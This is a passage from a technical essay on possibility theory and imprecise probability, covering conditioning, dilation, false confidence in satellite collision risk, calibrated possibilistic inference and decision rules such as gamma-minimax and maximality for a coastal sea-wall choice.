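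In the planner's table for the ice sheet, a middle rise with a stable sheet has possibility 0.4, and a stable sheet has possibility 1. If the sheet turns out to be stable, division gives a middle rise a possibility of 0.4. Natural extension gives it 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 0.57, where 0.3 is the lowest probability of a stable sheet with some other rise. The planner may choose any value from 0.4 to 0.57. If the sheet turns out to be unstable, which has necessity 0, natural extension gives every rise a possibility of 1.

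The lower limit comes from the joint possibilities. A high rise with an unstable sheet has possibility 0.2, and an unstable sheet has possibility 0.7. The ordinal version of possibility theory leaves a high rise at 0.2 after the planner learns that the sheet is unstable. But then the probability of both together could be at most 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the planner's price of 0.2 for a bet on both would be too high. Dividing 0.2 by 0.7 gives about 0.29, the smallest value that removes the conflict. The ordinal rule is therefore incoherent here, and division gives the lowest possibilities of any coherent rule.

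Janssen and colleagues prove that division remains coherent for a sequence of variables when we condition each one on all the earlier ones. It can fail when we condition in both directions. For example, the joint possibility of 0.4 for a middle rise and a stable sheet is coherent only if some allowed distribution gives the two together a probability of 0.4. Division limits the probability of a middle rise given a stable sheet to 0.4, so that distribution must make a stable sheet certain. Division also limits the probability of a stable sheet given a middle rise to 0.4/0.7, so the distribution must give a middle rise a probability of at least 0.7. Since a stable sheet is certain, the two together must also have a probability of at least 0.7, which contradicts the 0.4.

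The same reasoning creates a problem for independence. Two quantities are epistemically independent for a person if learning one would not change their prices for the other. Miranda and de Cooman, in *Epistemic independence in numerical possibility theory*, prove that neither the product rule nor the minimum rule is coherent with this judgement unless at least one of the two possibility functions takes only the values 0 and 1. For Walley's two witnesses, whose reports each have possibility 0.5 of being false, the product rule gives "both false" a possibility of 0.25. A distribution that reaches 0.25 must give each report a probability of at least 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 of being false, so at least one is false with probability 0.75 or more. But the possibility that at least one is false is only 0.5. The conflict is avoided only if "both false" has a possibility of at most 1/6.

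These theorems treat joint possibilities as upper limits on probability, but a model with random data also contains exact chances, such as the 0.117 chance of seven heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. When these chances are combined with a vacuous prior over the candidates, the generalised Bayes rule is the only coherent way to update, provided every candidate could have produced the data.

### A machine with nine settings

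Updating from f = 1 can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose a machine has a hidden setting from 1 to 9. When someone presses a button, it displays that setting with probability 0.2 and each of the other eight digits with probability 0.1. If it displays a 4, setting 4 gets possibility 1 and every other setting gets 0.5, so "the setting isn't 4" also has possibility 0.5.

A person who treats this as a selling price will sell, for 0.5, a bet that pays 1 if the display is wrong. The display is wrong with probability 0.8 whatever the setting, so the person pays out 0.8 on average and loses 0.3. Walley's theory counts an average loss under every setting as a sure loss, because further bets at the known chances can make the loss certain. The two-candidate coin didn't have this problem, since the plan gained money under one of the candidates.

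*Upper probabilities based only on the likelihood function* (Walley and Moral, 1999) proposes several safer rules that use only the likelihood, for problems with finitely many parameter values. The rules avoid sure loss and satisfy the likelihood principle, under which two sets of data with proportional likelihoods must lead to the same conclusions. They give vacuous results when the likelihood is constant, so someone who starts out ignorant remains so after seeing uninformative data. One of the rules also satisfies basic frequentist principles, which limit the chance of a misleading inference whatever the true value. *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle* (Walley, 2002) shows more generally that such principles are compatible with both the likelihood principle and coherence.

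One simple rule learns from the likelihood without a sure loss. It adds the relative likelihoods of all the values in a set and caps the total at 1. After the machine displays a 4, "the setting isn't 4" gets 8 × 0.5 = 4, capped at 1, so the person no longer sells the losing bet. The rule avoids a sure loss in every other problem too, because the posterior from a uniform prior always stays within its bounds. But we rejected this capped sum earlier because splitting a value into smaller parts raised its possibility. The maximum avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on how we divide the candidates, but this is also why a person who uses it loses money on the machine with nine settings.

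Houssineau repairs the incoherence of his updated outer measure by dropping the parameters whose possibility is below a threshold, as we saw for the coin. He points out that someone can start with f = 1 over all probability distributions for the data and still learn more than which distributions the data exclude outright. The repaired measure therefore avoids inertia. For example, after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a threshold of 0.15 puts the probability of heads between about 0.67 and 0.73.

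The repair makes each posterior coherent on its own, but not with the known chances. Suppose the machine displays a 4 three times in a row. Every other setting now has possibility 0.5³ = 0.125, which is below 0.15, so only setting 4 remains and its lower probability is 1. Yet the machine displays the true setting three times in a row with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and some wrong setting three times in a row with probability 8 × 0.1³ = 0.008. Someone who pays nearly 1 for a bet on the displayed digit whenever three match will lose half of those bets, whatever the setting. With a lower threshold, the same problem arises for a machine with more settings.

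### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

Credal sets have a different problem with learning, called dilation, in which the probability interval for an event widens whatever is observed. It can happen when an observation is evidence for the event under some distributions in the set and evidence against it under others. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed dilation in general in 1993.

In a 2006 example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, someone tosses a fair coin, and the world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler. We know nothing about who would win. We then learn only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

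Let p be the probability that the boxer wins, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the toss and the fight are independent, "heads and boxer" has probability p/2 and "tails and wrestler" has probability (1 − p)/2. A match therefore has probability 1/2, and given a match the probability of heads is p. Learning that the outcomes match changes the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the outcomes hadn't matched, the probability of heads would be 1 − p, which has the same range.

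Dempster's rule starts with a weight of 1/2 on "heads, with either winner" and 1/2 on "tails, with either winner". Learning that the coin lands heads exactly when the boxer wins reduces the first set to "heads and boxer" and the second to "tails and wrestler", and both keep their weights.

| | Coin landed heads | Boxer won |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Generalised Bayes rule | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
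| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Gelman found both answers hard to accept, but Dempster's is worse. A match has probability 1/2 whether the boxer or the wrestler wins, so it is no evidence about the fight. A Bayesian who began with a probability of 0.9 for the boxer would still have 0.9 after learning of the match.

Outer measures can reproduce both answers, depending on the order of the supremum and the average. If the winner is already fixed when the coin lands, the supremum goes outside the average. Both winners keep possibility 1 after the news, and the credibility of heads rises from 1/2 to 1, as under the generalised Bayes rule. If the winner can depend on the toss, the supremum goes inside the average, and the boxer gets credibility 1/2, as under Dempster's rule. That would be correct if a promoter saw the toss and always rigged the fight to match it.

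Houssineau objected in 2018 to conditioning on the match at all. The winner is a function of the fixed state and the toss is a function of the random outcome, so we must define both on the same space before we can ask whether they are equal. He argued that the two can be equal with certainty only if the toss always gives the same result, which contradicts the assumption that the coin is fair. This is a good objection to the claim that the fight must match any toss. But in Gelman's example we learn only that they matched once, which is an ordinary event with probability 1/2. The update rule in Houssineau's 2026 slides can handle this event because it allows a likelihood that depends on both the parameter and the random outcome.

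### When possibility functions widen

A possibility function compares each value with the best-supported one, so the possibility of a value can increase when the best-supported value changes. Houssineau links this to conflict between prior and data. When the planner heard of a sudden loss of ice, the best-supported rise changed from low to middle, and the possibility of a high rise went from 0.2 to 0.38. Had the ice stayed in place, the likelihoods for low, middle and high rises would have been 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the possibility of a high rise would have dropped to 0.13. The interval for a high rise widens after the loss of ice but would have narrowed had the ice stayed, so this isn't dilation in the strict sense.

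Possibility functions can also dilate in the strict sense. Suppose a coin may be fair, with possibility 1, or it may have two heads or two tails, each with possibility 0.5. The possibility of a trick coin is then 0.5. If a toss lands heads, a fair coin gets 1 × 0.5 and a two-headed coin gets 0.5 × 1, so both have possibility 1 after rescaling. If it lands tails, the same happens with the two-tailed coin. Either result raises the possibility of a trick coin from 0.5 to 1, although one toss is no evidence about whether the coin is a trick if the two kinds of trick are equally likely. The generalised Bayes rule also dilates here, but it raises the upper probability of a trick coin only to 2/3.

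Houssineau notes that there is no dilation when we start from f = 1. For events about the parameter, this is true but trivial, because an interval that already runs from 0 to 1 cannot widen. For random events it can fail, as the coin in Gelman's puzzle shows. Multiplying by the relative likelihood without the final rescaling also prevents dilation, because no possibility ever rises. The drawback is what Houssineau calls an open world. After one head, the fair coin and the two-headed coin would both have possibility 0.5, which allows for a coin that isn't on the list.

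He also argues that this widening is not a concern in large samples. At any fixed value, the curvature of −log f is the sum of the curvatures from the prior and from each observation, just as Fisher information accumulates in ordinary statistics. Once the best-supported value stabilizes, further data therefore usually narrow the function around it.

### Defects or correct reports

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used a case like Gelman's to argue against imprecise belief. You have no idea whether some claim is true. A friend who knows paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true sentence on the heads side. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads exactly if the claim is true. On the imprecise view, your belief in heads widens from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1,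 and it would have done the same if the denial had landed face up. White found this absurd, because you knew before the toss that your belief would widen, and you still know that the coin is fair.

James Joyce replied that the known chance of heads no longer determines what you should believe about heads, because heads and the claim are now either both true or both false. This seems right. In Gelman's puzzle, a bet on heads and a bet on the boxer have become the same bet, so they must have the same price. The news contains no information about the fight, so you must become as ignorant about the coin as you already were about the fight.

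Dilation might still lead a cautious person to pay to avoid free information. Before the news, they would pay up to 0.5 for a bet on heads, and they could see that buying it for 0.4 whichever news arrives would gain 0.1 on average. But after either piece of news, they would pay nothing for the bet.

Dilation also breaks a principle of belief revision, the study of how a rational person should change their beliefs. In the framework of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, someone who learns a fact consistent with their beliefs should add it and keep everything else. A match, for instance, is consistent with everything we believed about the coin, yet after hearing of it we no longer want to buy a bet on heads for 0.4. Coussement and colleagues show by counterexample that the two axioms expressing this principle can fail when we condition sets of acceptable and desirable gambles,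 and they trace the failure to the loss of precision in dilation. The axioms all hold in two special cases, classical propositional logic and precise conditional probabilities.

In 2014, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele asked whether a different update rule, or a ban on credal sets that dilate, could remove the problem. Changing the rule does not always help. In 2021, Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng compared the generalised Bayes rule with Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, which divides the lower probability of "A and y" by the lower probability of y. The geometric rule also allows no learning from a vacuous prior, because the lower probability of "A and y" is then 0. Gong and Meng concluded that such results arise when the assumptions built into a rule conflict with what the imprecise model leaves open, so the user has to judge which assumptions suit the problem.

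Inertia is easier to defend as logic than as a model of ignorance. If we leave every prior open, some priors will barely change whatever the data, and the generalised Bayes rule correctly reflects this. But few people who say they know nothing about a coin would still say so after seeing 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Their initial betting prices must have left out some opinion about how they would learn.

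Near-ignorance priors restore a little of that opinion. They are vacuous about some questions, such as the next toss, but not all. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model is the best-known example, and it can learn because its strength s is fixed. Its set of priors still includes some with almost all their weight near a bias of 0, but a head is nearly impossible at those biases, so after observing a single head, Bayes' rule moves the weight away from 0.

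This remedy fails if records can be wrong. Suppose a clerk misrecords each toss with probability 0.01. A coin with a bias of 0 can now produce a recorded head, so seven recorded heads and three tails have a small but positive probability at that bias. As a prior's weight moves closer to 0, so does its posterior's, and the lower probability of heads on the next toss is 0. By the same argument, the upper probability is 1. No number of recorded tosses changes this. The possibilistic rule avoids the problem because it compares a bias of 0 with better explanations of the record. Starting from f = 1, the same ten records give that bias a possibility of about 4 × 10⁻¹². This is the same kind of comparison that led to losses on the machine with nine settings.

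## False confidence and calibrated possibility

In the example of the machine with nine settings, one rule gave high confidence too quickly. We can also test for this fault without bets, by measuring how often a method strongly supports a false claim. Bayesian posteriors strongly support some false claims almost every time. A possibility function can keep this rate low for every false claim, but usually only after we adjust its values.

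### Two objects in orbit

When two orbiting objects are about to pass close to each other, tracking gives an estimate of their displacement at closest approach. Suppose the estimate has a normal error with standard deviation S in each of two directions. The objects collide if the true displacement is shorter than their combined radius R. The usual calculation treats the true displacement as normally distributed around the estimate, as a flat prior would imply, and adds up the probability of all displacements shorter than R.

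Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, point out an odd result. Suppose the tracking error is ten times the combined radius and the best estimate is a direct hit. The probability of collision is then:

1 − exp(−R²/2S²) = 1 − exp(−1/200) ≈ 0.005

No other estimate gives a higher collision probability, so the operator will be at least 99.5% sure of a miss whatever the tracking shows. If the tracking error doubles, that probability drops to about 0.12%. Engineers call this probability dilution.

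The relative likelihood of a displacement at distance r from the estimate is exp(−r²/2S²). If we use it as a possibility function, an estimated direct hit gives a collision a possibility of 1 and a miss a necessity of 0. If the estimated distance D is greater than R, the nearest displacement that would cause a collision is D − R away, so a collision has possibility exp(−(D − R)²/2S²). The last two columns below are for an estimated distance of five combined radii.

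| Tracking error ÷ combined radius | Probability of collision, direct hit estimated | Probability of collision, five radii estimated | Possibility of collision, five radii estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.0021 | 0.04 |
| 3.5 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.0044 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.98 |
| 160 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 1.00 |

As tracking gets worse, the possibility of a collision approaches 1, because the data can no longer rule one out. The probability of a collision first rises and then falls towards zero. Balch and colleagues say that tracking errors are usually more than ten times the size of the satellites, since the errors are usually hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across.

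Operators can respond by setting the alarm to go off at a very low collision probability. A NASA team that monitors close approaches treats anything above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. This threshold catches 91.2% of impending head-on collisions when the tracking error is ten times the objects' combined radius, 64.8% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than 33.74 times. The catch rate falls because the computed probability for objects on a head-on course is spread almost evenly between zero and a maximum that shrinks as the tracking error grows. At an error of twenty radii the maximum is 0.00125, and the threshold is 35% of that, so the alarm misses 35% of the collisions. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the alarm cannot go off until the tracking error is below about 170 metres.

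Balch and colleagues instead propose drawing an ellipsoid of four standard deviations around each object's estimated position, and manoeuvring whenever the two ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. Each ellipsoid fails to contain its object with probability 0.00113, so collisions happen in at most 0.227% of encounters. The rule doesn't limit unnecessary manoeuvres, and if there is time, they would collect more tracking data before manoeuvring.

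A Bayesian can defend the figure of 0.5%. If the true displacements in many encounters scatter evenly over a region much wider than the tracking error, about 0.5% of estimated direct hits end in a collision. Worse tracking lowers this share by making more harmless encounters look like direct hits, without making any satellite safer. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of alarms that are real, but it is dangerous as a reassurance. An operator who accepts 99.5% as safe enough will never move a satellite and so will prevent no collisions.

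### The theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that every ordinary posterior has this problem for some claims. Let the posterior have a density that, for almost all data, is bounded. Then for any true value θ, and any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and satisfies:

P_θ( posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ p

Here P_θ is the probability distribution of the data when θ is the true value. For example, with α = 0.05 and p = 0.99, some false claim gets a posterior probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of data sets.

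To prove this, choose a number η large enough that the posterior density stays below η everywhere with probability at least p. Take a neighbourhood B of the true value θ with size α/η. Whenever the density stays below η, B has posterior probability at most η × α/η = α. By additivity, the region outside B then has posterior probability at least 1 − α, although it does not contain θ.

Suppose our coin is exactly fair and we start with a uniform prior. After ten tosses, the posterior density near 0.5 is at most 2.71 whatever the result, so the range from 0.491 to 0.509 has a probability of at most 0.049. The false claim that the bias is outside this range therefore gets a probability of at least 95%, even after five heads and five tails. After a thousand tosses, the same problem remains for a range about 0.002 wide.

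The claim that the bias lies outside the range around 0.5 has a probability of 95% because it includes many small bands of biases, whose probabilities add up. A possibility function instead gives a claim the largest value of any bias it includes. After five heads in ten tosses, the range around 0.5 contains the best-supported bias, so the claim has necessity 0.

### Which claims suffer

One could reply to the coin example that almost any continuous distribution gives a tiny interval a tiny probability, so the result shouldn't surprise anyone. A Bayesian who seriously thinks the coin may be exactly fair should also give that exact value a positive prior probability, but the theorem rules this out by assuming a density. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) admits that such cases are obvious, and that this is partly why most statisticians haven't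 taken the theorem seriously. He then identifies a class of claims that have false confidence but don't just exclude a tiny set of values.

His result assumes a normal estimate with known variance and a flat prior. If two objects will just touch, their true displacement lies on the edge of the disc of collisions. Over repeated data, the posterior probability of the half-plane beyond the tangent to the disc at that point is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which is acceptable for a claim on the borderline. But "no collision" includes that half-plane and everything else outside the disc, so its posterior probability is always higher. If the tracking error equals the combined radius, the posterior probability of "no collision" is never below exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, even though the claim is false.

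The same argument works for the complement of any convex region with a curved boundary. In *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023), Martin gives a condition under which a claim is safe from false confidence. In practice, the claims that meet it mostly have straight boundaries. He suspects that all non-linear claims suffer at least mildly, but this remains unproved. *Possibilistic inferential models* gives an example about the point where a regression line crosses zero, which depends on the ratio of two parameters. The true line crosses at −3, but in 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 points each, a standard Bayesian posterior often gave high probability to the false claim that it crosses to the right of −1.

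These examples show that false confidence is not a trivial problem, but they don't show that most posterior probabilities are misleading. They give no reason to doubt the probability that a coin's bias is above 0.5, for instance. According to *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), the practical difficulty is that an analyst generally doesn't know which claims are affected.

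### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of Bayesian collision probabilities but argue that an additive distribution can still be used to assess collision risk. For each distance d, their confidence that the true distance is at most d equals the probability of getting an estimate larger than the one observed if the true distance were d.

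In a simulation, two objects have a combined radius of 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99, so they only just collide. As the tracking error grows, the Bayesian probability of a miss rises. The confidence in a miss averages about 50% and exceeds 95% in only 5% of data sets. In one example, the estimated distance is 5 and the tracking error is 2.5. The Bayesian 90% interval for the distance runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and just excludes the true distance, while the confidence interval runs from 0 to 8.63. The Bayesian probability of a collision is about 0.05, and the confidence in one is 0.22. The possibility function for the displacement gives 0.49. It is the most cautious of the three because it was built for the whole displacement, while the confidence distribution was built for the distance alone.

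Cunen and colleagues also note that experienced risk assessors know about dilution and use the collision probability to pick out dangerous encounters, not to certify safe ones.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that the theorem covers every additive distribution, including this one. A confidence distribution is reliable for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is at most 2". They simulate data with a true distance of 2 and consider the false claim that it is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. Confidence in this claim tends to be close to 1, for the same reason as with the fair coin.

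The reply concedes that satellite operators care only about a one-sided claim, so the confidence distribution works for collisions. But it is not free of false confidence in general, as its proponents had claimed it was. To fix this, the reply proposes using 1 − |2C(d) − 1| as a possibility function for the distance, where C(d) is the confidence that the distance is at most d. In the same simulation, the necessity of the false two-sided claim tends to be small.

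### From relative likelihood to calibrated possibility

Giving up additivity isn't enough to prevent false confidence, because a belief function can be so nearly additive that it behaves like a probability. We also need to limit how often errors occur, and Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu proposed a standard for this called validity. Whatever the true value, a true hypothesis should get possibility at most α with frequency at most α. For a false hypothesis, this means its necessity reaches 1 − α with frequency at most α.

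Martin's possibilistic inferential models meet this standard in two steps:

1. Rank the candidate values by their relative likelihood R(x, θ), where x is the observed data.
2. Replace each relative likelihood by the probability, if θ were true, of getting one that low or lower:

π(θ) = P_θ{ R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ) }

Here X stands for the data that θ might have produced. The most likely value of θ still has possibility 1, because no relative likelihood exceeds 1. The possibility π(θ) is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test of θ.

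For the coin that gave seven heads in ten tosses, a bias of 0.5 has relative likelihood 0.44. A fair coin gives a relative likelihood that low or lower if it lands heads at most three or at least seven times in ten tosses. The probability of this is 352/1,024, so the calibrated possibility of a 0.5 bias is 0.34.

| Bias | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
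| Relative likelihood | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Calibrated possibility | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

Calibration raises the necessity of the claim that the bias is above 0.5 from 0.56 to 0.66. It usually lowers the possibility values here, but it raises the possibility of a bias of 0.3 from 0.034 to 0.039.

The size and direction of the correction depend on the number of unknowns. With normal errors and one unknown, a relative likelihood of 0.05 becomes 0.014. With two unknowns it stays at 0.05, so the possibility function for the satellites was already calibrated. With ten unknowns it becomes 0.82, because the true combination of values has a relative likelihood of 0.05 or less in 82% of data sets. The uncalibrated posterior from f = 1 can therefore be far too confident in a model with many parameters.

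With counts, the calibrated possibility can jump as the bias changes. Three heads and seven heads are equally extreme at a bias of 0.5, but just below 0.5, three heads are slightly more compatible with the coin, and the calibrated possibility drops from 0.34 to 0.23. Martin and Patel (2026), in *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models*, prove that such jumps occur with discrete data. The jumps matter for computation because a common shortcut is to sample from a probability distribution that approximates the possibility function. When there are jumps, this distribution generally has to put positive probability on single values of the bias, which depend on the data.

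### Why it is valid

Let θ be the true value, and let F(r) be the probability under θ that R(X, θ) is at most r. The calibrated possibility of θ is then F(R(X, θ)). Since F never decreases, the numbers r with F(r) ≤ α form an interval at the bottom of the scale. R(X, θ) falls in this interval with probability at most α, because F doesn't exceed α there. Therefore:

P_θ{ π(θ) ≤ α } ≤ α

A true hypothesis contains the true value θ, so its possibility is at least π(θ). Its possibility can therefore be α or lower only when π(θ) is α or lower, which happens with probability at most α. If a claim is false, its complement is true, and the claim's necessity is one minus the complement's possibility. False confidence is therefore limited, because a false claim receives necessity of 1 − α or more with probability at most α. The values whose possibility exceeds α also form a confidence set, which contains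 θ with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof holds however we choose the hypothesis. If any true hypothesis has a possibility of at most α, then so does θ itself, so a single event covers every possible mistake. Kim and Zhai (2026), in *Possibilistic Radial Transport for Approximate IM Inference*, stress that in practice a researcher may look at the data and then change the hypothesis, as long as α stays fixed. The computation can be slow, since we may have to simulate many data sets for each candidate value. Kim and Zhai speed this up by training a neural network to produce samples, though they have no theoretical bound on its error.

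Calibration also removes the loss on the machine with nine settings. After the machine displays a 4 once, calibration raises the possibility of every other setting from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability that the machine displays a wrong digit. A person who sells a bet on "the setting isn't 4" at a price of 0.8 breaks even on average.

### Ten sunrises

Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen so far. His rule gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n trials. A prior proposed by Harold Jeffreys gives (n + ½)/(n + 1). The maximum-likelihood estimate is 1, which implies that success is certain after only a finite run of successes.

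*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) applies the calibrated possibility function to this problem. After ten successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence set for the chance of success runs from 0.733 to 1. Chances from about 0.963 upwards all have possibility 1. The paper gives 0.9 as the point where possibility reaches 1, which contradicts its own finding that the range from 0.7 to 0.9 has possibility 0.42.

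That range has necessity 0, because chances closer to 1 explain ten successes better. A uniform prior still gives the range a posterior probability of 0.29. Martin and colleagues argue that being compatible with the evidence shouldn't count as support, and that a claim deserves positive necessity only if no alternative explains the data perfectly.

The single estimate is the number with the smallest upper expected squared error, calculated with a Choquet integral. It generally lies between the estimates from Laplace's rule and Jeffreys' prior, but for two successes in two trials it equals Laplace's 0.75. For ten successes in ten trials, Laplace's rule gives 0.917, Jeffreys' prior gives 0.955, and the new estimate is about 0.94.

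This avoids choosing between two priors that are both meant to represent ignorance, but it requires other choices, since a different measure of error or a different ranking of the candidates would give another number. The three estimates are also so close that the argument for the new one has to depend on validity, which is a property of the whole possibility function and not of this estimate.

### Data that nobody observed

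The calibrated possibility of a fair coin depends on results that didn't occur, such as two or nine heads, so it also depends on the plan for the experiment, unlike the relative likelihood of 0.44. If the plan was to toss until the third tail, a fair coin's relative likelihood is 0.44 or lower when that tail comes on the third toss, or on the tenth or later. For a fair coin, the probability of one of these outcomes is 0.125 + 0.090, so the calibrated possibility is 0.21 instead of 0.34.

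This violates the likelihood principle, because the two plans give proportional likelihoods. Jeffreys complained that a true hypothesis may be rejected because it "has not predicted observable results that have not occurred".

Martin and colleagues answer that we can't tell how badly data fit a hypothesis without knowing what other data we would have expected under the hypothesis. They add that a method can satisfy the likelihood principle and still be reliable, but only by being less informative. In the coin example, if we don't know which of the two plans the tosser followed, we can use the larger possibility for each bias, which is 0.34 for a fair coin. This is valid under both plans, but someone who knows that the tosser was waiting for the third tail could have used the more informative 0.21.

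A more serious objection is that validity limits how often we are misled on average over all the data that might arise, so a valid method can still fail badly for the kind of data we happen to have. When the machine with nine settings displays a 4 three times in a row, every other setting gets a calibrated possibility of 0.008, the probability of three matching wrong digits, so setting 4 has necessity 0.992. Yet three matching displays are wrong half the time, so bets on the displayed setting at a price of 0.992 lose money on average. The method remains valid because three matching wrong digits are rare.

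### Sharper results and several sources

A function that gives every value possibility 1 regardless of the data is valid but useless. Martin's construction loses no information for large samples, but for small samples there may be several valid functions to choose from. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* proposes comparing them by the expected area under each function's curve, which equals the expected length of its confidence sets averaged over all levels.

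In *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections*, Raner (2026) applies this measure to five lifetimes that follow an exponential distribution with unknown mean θ. Let u be the total of the five lifetimes divided by θ. Ranking the candidate means by u⁶e⁻ᵘ before calibrating gives the smallest area. Ranking them by relative likelihood, which is proportional to u⁵e⁻ᵘ, gives an area 8.7% larger, and an older recommendation, u⁴e⁻ᵘ, gives one about 60% larger, though all three are exactly valid.

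Which function is best depends on the scale. Under the same theory, the relative likelihood is best if we measure lengths on the scale of log θ, and u⁴e⁻ᵘ is best if the quantity of interest is the failure rate 1/θ. Choosing a scale is therefore still a problem, though a milder one, because the choice affects this measure of efficiency but not validity.

Combining calibrated possibilities can destroy their calibration. Suppose two independent studies each give some bias a calibrated possibility of 0.2. The minimum of the two is 0.2, but if that bias is the true one, the minimum will be 0.2 or less with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and calibration allows at most 0.2. Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, shows that the usual rules for combining possibility functions generally lose validity in this way. His remedy is to combine the values, calibrate the result, and then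 rescale it so that its largest value is 1. Rescaling can only raise the values, so it preserves validity.

For two independent studies with exactly calibrated continuous values, recalibration turns a minimum of m into 1 − (1 − m)² and a product of t into t(1 − ln t). If both studies give 0.2, the minimum becomes 0.36 and the product of 0.04 becomes 0.17, which is sharper. If they give 0.01 and 1, the minimum becomes 0.02 and the product 0.06, so neither rule is always sharper.

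When the studies may depend on each other in any way, the calculation for the product no longer holds. Doubling the minimum is still valid, because the probability that at least one of two values is m or less can't exceed 2m. For the two values of 0.2, this gives 0.4. Cella also treats exchangeable sources, whose joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. These arise when an analyst splits one data set at random several times so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a lucky split. Exchangeability sometimes permits a sharper result than arbitrary dependence does.

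## Choosing an act when the probabilities are not settled

A calibrated possibility function limits how often we strongly support a false claim, but the coastal planner still has to decide what to build. With a single probability distribution, the usual rule is to choose the act with the lowest expected loss. A credal set instead gives each act a range of expected losses, and the ranges often overlap.

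### Four rules and a sea wall

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules for this situation. He states them for gains. For losses, they are:

- Gamma-minimax: choose the act with the lowest upper expected loss. (The Greek letter gamma is a traditional name for the set of distributions.)
- Maximality, Walley's rule: reject an act if some other act has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set.
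- E-admissibility, Levi's rule: keep an act if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set.
- Interval dominance: reject an act if its lower expected loss is above the upper expected loss of some other act.

Before applying any of the four rules, we discard acts that are never better than some other act and sometimes worse. We also assume that the act doesn't affect the unknown quantity, which is safe here because building a wall doesn't change the sea level. If the set contains only one distribution, all four rules reduce to minimising expected loss.

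Suppose the planner can choose no wall, a medium wall or a high wall. The losses below, in millions of euros, include construction costs and flood damage. The last two columns use the planner's possibilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Act | Low rise | Middle rise | High rise | Lower expected loss | Upper expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Medium wall | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 10.8 |
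| High wall | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The upper expected losses are Choquet integrals. With no wall, the worst loss is 50 at possibility levels up to 0.2, 10 at levels from 0.2 to 0.7, and 0 above that, so the average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 15. For the medium wall, the average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8. Gamma-minimax therefore selects the medium wall.

Maximality rejects only the high wall, because the medium wall has an expected loss of at most 10.8 under every distribution in the set. It keeps the other two acts because which of them has the lower expected loss depends on the distribution. If the rise is certain to be low, the expected loss is 0 with no wall and 6 with the medium wall. If the three bands have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected loss is 15 with no wall and 10.8 with the medium wall. E-admissibility and interval dominance keep the same two acts.

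With no information about the rise (f = 1), each act's upper expected loss is its largest loss, which is 50, 30 or 15. Gamma-minimax now selects the high wall. Maximality rules out no act, because each is best for some band.

Under deep uncertainty, gamma-minimax always gives the planner a cautious act. But the choice depends entirely on the worst case that someone has thought to list, and the planner spends 15 million even if the sea hardly rises. Maximality leaves the three acts unranked, which correctly reflects the information available. The planner then needs some other reason to choose, and if the council waits for one, that has the same effect as choosing not to build a wall.

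Between these extremes, the possibility h of a high rise determines the choice. The upper expected loss of the medium wall is 6 + 24h, so gamma-minimax switches to the high wall when h exceeds 0.375. Maximality stops rejecting the high wall at the same value.

Houssineau's supremum formula also favours the medium wall, giving 10 for no wall, 6 for the medium wall and 15 for the high wall. But if every act also requires a survey that costs 10, the formula gives 14, 16 and 25, so the planner would build nothing. A cost that is the same for every act shouldn't affect the choice, and with the Choquet integral it doesn't. The formula's incoherence therefore affects decisions as well as prices.

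### Where the rules disagree

Troffaes gives an example in which the rules lead to different choices. The probability that a coin lands heads is between 0.28 and 0.7, and someone must choose one of six gambles. Because the payoffs are expressed as gains rather than losses, gamma-minimax becomes gamma-maximin, which selects the gamble with the highest lower expected gain.

| Gamble | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep it |
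|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
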